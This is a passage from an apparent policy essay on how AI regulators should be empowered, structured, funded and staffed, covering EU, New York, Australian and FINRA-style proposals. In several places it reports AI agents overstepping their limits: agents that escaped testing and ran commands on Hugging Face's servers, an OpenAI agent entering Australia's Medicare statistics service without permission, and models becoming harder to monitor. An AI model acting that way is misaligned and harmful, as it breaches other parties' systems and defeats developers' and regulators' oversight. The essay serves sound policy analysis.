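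The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

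In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after getting its powers, the Commission had asked questions but announced no finding, order or fine.

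### Does the Act cover tests?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the Commission therefore has no authority over the break-ins. The Commission could argue that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research, as Bloomberg's sources suggested.

The Act gives this reply some support. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale and use. If the exemption covered everything that happens in a laboratory, the reference to development would mean very little.

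The argument is stronger for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had already put it on the EU market, the exemption would fit it poorly. But an unreleased model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI could argue that it had no duties for that model yet.

The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses this phrase for temporary trials outside the laboratory with human participants and prior approval. Neither company planned such a trial, so a court would have to stretch the definition to include agents that escaped and ran commands on another company's servers.

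The dates could cause another dispute. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's security or risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

### What a breach costs in New York

New York's law expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so it would not depend on this argument. From January 2027, large frontier developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. If Northlight had promised in its safety framework to keep agents off the internet during testing, and they reached it anyway, Northlight could face a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

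The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks, doesn't report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but this penalty clause doesn't mention them. The law doesn't give injured people a new right to sue.

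For a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year, the maximums would be very different.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine on a model provider | $300 million | 3% |
| EU daily payment for an AI system | About $1.4 million a day | 0.014% a day |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.03% |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 0.01% |

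New York's penalties could add up if a court counted many separate violations, but one of these developers would need about a hundred violations to owe as much as the EU could impose in a single fine.

### Which penalties change behaviour

Large fines alone don't always deter companies. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer paid $2.3 billion for illegally promoting several medicines. The settlement was its fourth over illegal marketing since 2002 and amounted to less than three weeks of its sales. The EU's maximum fine on a model provider equals about eleven days of sales.

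Publicity about a penalty can hurt a firm more than the penalty itself. Armour, Mayer and Polo found in a 2017 study of British financial firms that reputational damage cost a punished firm's shareholders almost nine times as much as the penalty. These losses occurred only when the firm had harmed people it traded with, such as customers or investors, and the market barely reacted when it had harmed outsiders.

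Tallwood's customers are employers, not the applicants ShortRank might harm. Bad publicity could still worry employers who fear being sued. But if the British result carries over to AI, a regulator should rely less on publicity and more on fines and orders in cases like this.

A restriction that lasts until a company fixes the problem is harder to treat as a business expense than a fine. Wells Fargo, an American bank, paid $185 million in 2016 after its staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its controls. The bank could not pay to end this restriction, and it took more than seven years to satisfy the regulator. This is only one case, and reform was slow, but the restriction kept the bank's executives working on the problem long after they would have forgotten a fine.

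The closest equivalent for a frontier developer would be an order not to release its next model until outside tests showed that its agents could no longer escape. The delay could cost the developer far more than 3 per cent of turnover if competitors released their models in the meantime, so the regulator would need good evidence and the developer would need a quick way to appeal.

More inspections are not enough if penalties don't follow. In another experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues more than doubled the chance that a polluting factory would be inspected. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator did not impose costly penalties any more often, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

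Companies may also avoid reporting incidents if they expect every report to lead to a penalty. New York partly avoids this problem by penalising developers that fail to report incidents and by keeping the reports out of public records. But a developer that broke its own framework would still be reporting evidence against itself. Lowering the penalty for developers that report promptly would help.

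### When the weights are already public

If Northlight published NL-5's weights and researchers then found that the model could shut down hospital networks, the Commission could fine Northlight and order it to withdraw the model. But people who already had copies could keep using them.

Model weights are hard to recall once they leak. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies stayed in circulation. Websites can use digital fingerprints to block exact copies, but not copies that someone has trained a little further.

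The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent makes allowance for some of these limits. If users bypass a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open-source. The ban also applies to anyone who deploys a system to make such images, so authorities can act against a deployer even when the provider can no longer control the model.

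An oversight body could take similar action against companies that sell access to NL-5 or build products on it, because these companies have addresses and customers. It could order them to add safeguards or stop. It could also warn hospitals and their software suppliers privately, and give them time to repair the weaknesses before the details became public. The repairs would protect hospitals from any copy of NL-5 that exploited those weaknesses, including copies nobody could trace.

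## Where the body sits, who pays for it and who staffs it

An AI regulator can have strong legal powers but lack the independence, money or experts to use them. The form lawmakers choose for the regulator affects all three. Every form carries a risk of *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

| Form | Example | Authority | Expertise | Speed | Where undue influence may come from |
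|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Australia's planned regulator | Whatever the legislature grants | Must hire most of its experts | Slow to start | Politicians who appoint its leaders, and lobbyists |
| Office in an existing regulator | New York's DIGIT | Builds on an established regulator | Good at inspections, new to AI | Quicker to start | The host's priorities |
| Central office with sector authorities | The EU | Split by product and provider | Models at the centre, uses elsewhere | Depends partly on 27 countries | Trade and industrial policy |
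| Self-regulatory organisation | FINRA, for American brokers | Binds members under a government supervisor | Can pay industry salaries | Fast once membership is compulsory | The members that fund it |

### The case for leaving AI to existing regulators

Lawmakers could also leave AI to the existing regulators of medicine, banking and other fields, who already know those fields. The FDA already reviews AI that reads medical scans, and a new AI agency would need its own medical experts to do the same. Existing regulators can also act without waiting for an AI law. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

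But these regulators can act only within their own fields. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Verma, Salha and fellow students at Dartmouth College, describes the gaps in the US. Laws against discrimination apply to automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its chatbot, but it has no general authority over AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has written a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

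Some systems don't fit neatly into any one of these fields. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that UK regulators did not comprehensively monitor recruitment, so a product like ShortRank might get no routine checks. A frontier model can affect many fields at once. If NL-5 could break into computers, it would endanger hospitals, banks and power companies. Each of their regulators would have to test it, and they would compete for the same few experts.

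In December 2025, the Australian government chose to rely mainly on existing laws to regulate AI. The following June, an OpenAI agent got into the reporting service for the country's Medicare statistics without permission. The effect on the service was minor, but OpenAI told the government only months later. On 10 November 2026, the government announced a dedicated regulator, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. One incident is no reason to take AI that reads medical scans away from medical regulators, but it does suggest that a country needs someone to whom frontier developers must report.

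### Starting a new agency

Under the Australian plan, developers would have to secure their models, let outsiders evaluate them, publish safety frameworks and report incidents promptly. The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, though White's report gives no figures. It would work with the country's AI Safety Institute on technical oversight, so it could start before recruiting all its own experts.

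In 2023 Spain created a new agency, AESIA, the first national AI supervisor in the EU. It began work in A Coruña the next year, and the government planned for it to have about 80 staff. A dedicated agency can leave some fields to existing regulators. A bill the government proposed in 2025 would leave creditworthiness software to the Bank of Spain and some biometric systems to the data protection authority. AESIA would supervise much of the rest, probably including ShortRank.

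Verma and colleagues want a US agency that would certify AI systems before release but not regulate research and development. A secretary of AI would lead it. A review board of engineers, doctors, lawyers, ethicists and other experts would examine systems, and the agency would limit appointments of people with significant financial ties to the companies under review. The president would nominate board members for terms of two to four years, and both houses of Congress would confirm them.

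The students compare their agency's independence to that of the Federal Reserve, but Federal Reserve governors serve for 14 years, so no president can quickly replace them all. The proposed terms of two to four years offer little such protection. Confirmation by both houses is also legally doubtful, because the Constitution gives the power to confirm to the Senate alone. The proposal is also unclear about the board's workload. In one passage the board evaluates "all AI systems", which would include every note-taking app, while in another it reviews only the riskiest tier.

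A bigger gap is that the agency would not regulate development, so it would have had no say over the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The students admit that no regulatory system can fully escape lobbying, and they do not explain who would pay for the agency.

In the United States, a new agency would also struggle to stay independent of the president. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that, after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

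Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The FAA itself has depended on the industry it regulates. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked enough experts. Boeing staff withheld information about a new flight-control system, which contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. An AI agency that relied on developers' staff to interpret its tests would run a similar risk.

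### An office inside New York's financial regulator

In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, to enforce New York's AI rules. It would sit within the Department of Financial Services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). The RAISE Act's office for frontier developers is in the same department.

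The department already has lawyers, inspectors and a way of billing companies for supervision. It also has experience handling urgent technical reports. Since 2017, its cybersecurity rules have required financial firms to report certain incidents within 72 hours. Frontier developers will usually face the same deadline from January.

The department has less expertise in AI itself. An inspector who has spent ten years inspecting insurers can probably tell whether Northlight followed its own procedures, but not whether its tests of NL-5 were any good. AI oversight will also compete with the department's other work, such as in March 2023, when it had to close Signature Bank over a weekend.

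State officials may also be more lenient than federal ones. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examined alternately on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. The researchers linked the difference to state officials' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their more limited resources. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy may be a weaker motive for leniency in New York than in California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters.

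### The EU's AI Office and the national authorities

The EU divides supervision between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, the AI Office supervises most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities remain responsible for regulated products and certain sensitive fields, such as policing, border control, the courts and finance.

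| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| NL-5 itself | The AI Office |
| A hiring tool that Northlight builds on NL-5 | The AI Office |
| ShortRank, if Tallwood builds it on NL-5 | A national market surveillance authority |
| The scan reader | A national authority for medical devices |
| A bank's software for assessing borrowers | A national financial supervisor |

The two hiring tools could treat the same applicant equally badly, but she would have to know who developed the underlying model to work out which authority was in charge. There is still a reason for the split, because a fault in Northlight's tool may come from NL-5, and only the AI Office has the power to examine both the tool and the model. If the fault is in ShortRank, the national authority will need the AI Office's help to trace it.

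Some products also fall under other EU laws. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a think tank. She would use the Digital Services Act mainly for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act for duties concerning the model. Both enforcement teams work for the Commission, and she recommends that they connect their risk assessments.

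The central office has moved faster than many national authorities, some of which were set up late. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some legislators still consider it too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

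The AI Office is also more exposed to politics than a separate agency would be, because it answers to commissioners who are responsible for trade and economic growth too. Uuk summarises a *New York Times* report that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because doing so might cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

### How FINRA makes and enforces rules

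A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run and industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Most proposals for one in AI follow the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA, and members' fees pay for most of its work. Thomas reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

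FINRA's staff draft a new rule and its board approves it. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule or begin proceedings that could end in rejection, and the whole review can take up to 240 days. Once approved, the rule binds every member. The SEC can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules, though it seldom does.

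To enforce the rules, FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and question their staff. Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests a case, a hearing panel decides it, and the firm can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can impose fines, suspend brokers or bar them from working for any member firm. A bar is powerful because almost every firm a broker could work for is a member.

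FINRA's record is mixed. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found from its public database that 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through a separate advisory business. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite detailed warnings, so the case doesn't show that either form of regulator is better.

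### A FINRA for AI: two plans and a stalled order

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for the most capable models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body would review. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the money so that the body could hire leading researchers and buy enough computing power for large tests.

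The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. A model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would voluntarily share such models with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and look for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

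At first the body would develop its tests in consultation with the companies it was testing, and only later write secret tests of its own. It would also start without FINRA's main source of power, which is that brokers who leave must stop dealing with the public. Developers could leave a voluntary scheme and keep selling their models.

Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the plan. Altman himself proposed an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries as well as companies. Axios reports that critics fear such schemes would entrench the largest companies. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but a start-up would face the full process once its model became a serious rival.

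Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the administration also had one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would jointly set safety standards, according to the article, which Claims Journal reprinted. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test and what the SEC would do. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not seen it.

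Thomas, who supports a FINRA for AI, accepts that the SEC has unmatched experience of supervising self-regulatory organisations. But the SEC lacks the technical expertise and secure facilities to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The supervisor could require the industry to produce a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the industry's response was inadequate. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors, and each governor would need majority support from both groups.

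Hassabis wanted the new body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation. By 28 August, progress on the draft had reportedly stalled (Hess, *US still pinning down AI approach*, 2026).

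In September the White House signed its voluntary accord with the AI companies instead, and Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with them over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair, with Bessent and Vance as members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December neither plan had produced a regulator, though the White House task force's recommendations, due around mid-February, could revive the idea.

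### Could private rules bind AI developers?

An executive order would have given such a body only limited powers. Thomas thinks a law is essential to make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force and exempt the companies' safety talks from competition law. Until one passes, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the agreement's standards.

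A law would still have to keep government in charge, because US courts do not let Congress hand regulatory power to a private organisation without public supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI organisation that wanted to expel a developer would probably also have to wait for its supervisor to review the decision.

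Conservatives disagree about whether this supervision is enough. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the newspaper published an article a year earlier calling such organisations opaque, unaccountable and an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The 2026 article still supports one for AI because the technology moves much faster than ordinary federal rulemaking.

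Thomas adds that a president could not dismiss the board of a private organisation, and that Congress has never given a government regulator industry funding, freedom over pay and faster rulemaking together. But Thomas overlooks how close some regulators have come. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, gets its money from the national banks it supervises and pays above ordinary civil service rates. Congress could model a public AI regulator on it, though the president could still replace the new regulator's head.

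### Taxes, fees and levies

A regulator funded by taxes doesn't need the goodwill of the companies it supervises, but legislators can cut its budget. The AI Office relies mainly on the EU budget, and according to Uuk's summary of the *New York Times* report, staffing and budget constraints hamper enforcement. Providers pay directly for any outside assessments.

New York will instead charge large frontier developers for all the direct and indirect costs of administering its law. The New York State Senate's text divides these costs into "pro rata shares" but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose administering the law costs $10 million a year, and the ten developers that have to pay have combined revenue of $200 billion.

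| Developer's revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $1 million (0.17% of revenue) | $30,000 (0.005%) |
| $60 billion | $1 million (0.002% of revenue) | $3 million (0.005%) |

Setting shares by revenue is easier on the smaller company, but one developer would then provide 30 per cent of the budget. Such dependence can be dangerous if the company is free to change regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 per cent of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks. Officials were lenient with the bank until it collapsed. Lenders could choose their regulator by changing their type of charter, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the same office in 2007. Congress voted to abolish the office three years later. A frontier developer has much less leverage over New York's regulator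 because it can escape only by leaving the New York market.

A levy also needs a suitable base. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges very large platforms a supervision fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Companies that made a loss therefore paid nothing, however many users they had. A similar levy on AI developers could miss some of the most important ones, because they spend more than they earn.

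Thomas would charge a levy on companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, including those who run foreign or open-weight models. If these companies sold $200 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $200 million. He expects this to reduce each developer's influence over the budget. But Google sells computing power and develops frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so much of the money would still come from companies with an interest in the outcome.

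### Did user fees make the FDA lenient?

Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, and device manufacturers since 2002. Industry fees now provide nearly half of the agency's budget. An application to clear the scan reader would have cost about $26,000 in the 2026 fiscal year, with a discount for small companies. The manufacturer pays whether or not the FDA clears the device, so the agency earns nothing extra by clearing it.

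In return for the fees that drug companies pay, the FDA agrees to target times for its reviews. It negotiates both with industry every five years, and Congress then writes the fees into law. Before the fees began in 1992, the FDA commonly took more than two years to decide on a new drug. The fees let it hire more reviewers, and a typical decision soon took about a year.

The targets seem to have affected some decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs it approved at other times. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. A later study by Carpenter and others also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

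In a separate 2008 study, Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to new drugs. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew.

This evidence counts more against rigid deadlines than against fees. An AI regulator could make the same mistake without charging fees. Suppose officials have 30 days to review NL-5 and get a worrying but ambiguous result on day 28. They will be under pressure to approve the model unless the law lets them stop the clock. Negotiating funding with developers creates a separate risk, because developers will ask for quick decisions and have less reason to ask for inspections after release.

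### Keeping industry money out of standard-setting

The FDA's fees pay for officials who apply existing standards. Frontier AI has few agreed standards, so whoever funds the first ones may influence what counts as safe. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy therefore want to separate three kinds of work.

| Work | Who should pay or carry it out |
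|---|---|
| Defining "safe" and "tested" | Only money from outside the industry |
| Building shared testing tools | AI companies can pay and lend engineers |
| Evaluating models | Institutions with a public-interest record, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology |

A regulator funded by AI companies has been compared to credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. There is good evidence that payment affected those ratings. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did during this period. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, particularly for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or were of lower quality.

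The comparison with credit rating agencies fits competing evaluators better than a single regulator, because a bond issuer can take its business to another agency. If every developer must pay one organisation a fixed levy, no developer gains much by threatening to leave. Industry could still shape a standard through the people who write it. Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern about FINRA, where public governors outnumber industry governors but may develop their own conflicts of interest.

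Taxes could fund standard-writing without industry money, but the administration that pays could then push for standards that suit it. Foundations could also fund it, but they would need to be checked because some of their donors own shares in AI companies. Still, writing a standard costs far less than testing a frontier model, so standard-writing is the cheapest part of oversight to keep independent.

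Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to commit to several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, including access to models that only their own staff use. A developer that disliked a finding could not then quietly withdraw either. Because the organisation would hold secrets from every leading laboratory, it would be an attractive target for spies, so they want rules on classified findings in place before it makes any.

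### Who will do the work?

The EU unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people in late July 2026, as Stan reports. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office. At the end of September, the *New York Times* reported that the AI safety unit had only about 40 people, so most of the 38 had presumably gone to other teams or not yet started.

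Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Between 103 and 306 models are forecast to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If 36 people had to follow them, each would have about 3 to 8.5 models. With 160 people, each would have about 0.6 to 1.9. The team will have to concentrate on a few models in either case, so a higher threshold could help it as much as extra staff.

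Other governments have recruited more evaluators by keeping them separate from enforcement. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. It tests frontier models but cannot fine a developer or stop a release.

Thomas puts the pay of a top AI engineer at about $1 million a year. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000. The cost of matching industry pay would be manageable, since 36 engineers at $1 million each would cost $36 million a year, or 0.36 per cent of one developer's revenue if it earns $10 billion. Persuading legislators to pay officials several times a legislator's salary is harder.

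Not every post needs a salary of this kind. Checking Tallwood's records requires people who understand statistics and employment law, and the FDA already employs scientists who can judge a scan reader. Only a small group needs to know how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model like NL-5. A regulator could pay these specialists more, or borrow them from companies for a year or two, as Thomas suggests for the committees that draft technical rules. But an engineer on loan from Northlight should not test NL-5 or a direct competitor's model. The engineer may also hesitate to upset any company in the industry that could be a future employer.

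Nguyen and colleagues would rather make evaluation a career. Government could pay for students' degrees in return for years of service, as American intelligence agencies do, and set conflict-of-interest rules so that the job is more than a step towards working at an AI lab. Producing experienced evaluators this way will take years. Thomas would also license the safety officers inside AI companies, who would sign off on evaluations and could lose their licence if they approved something they should not have. The developer would still pay them, but they would have a professional reason to refuse to sign.
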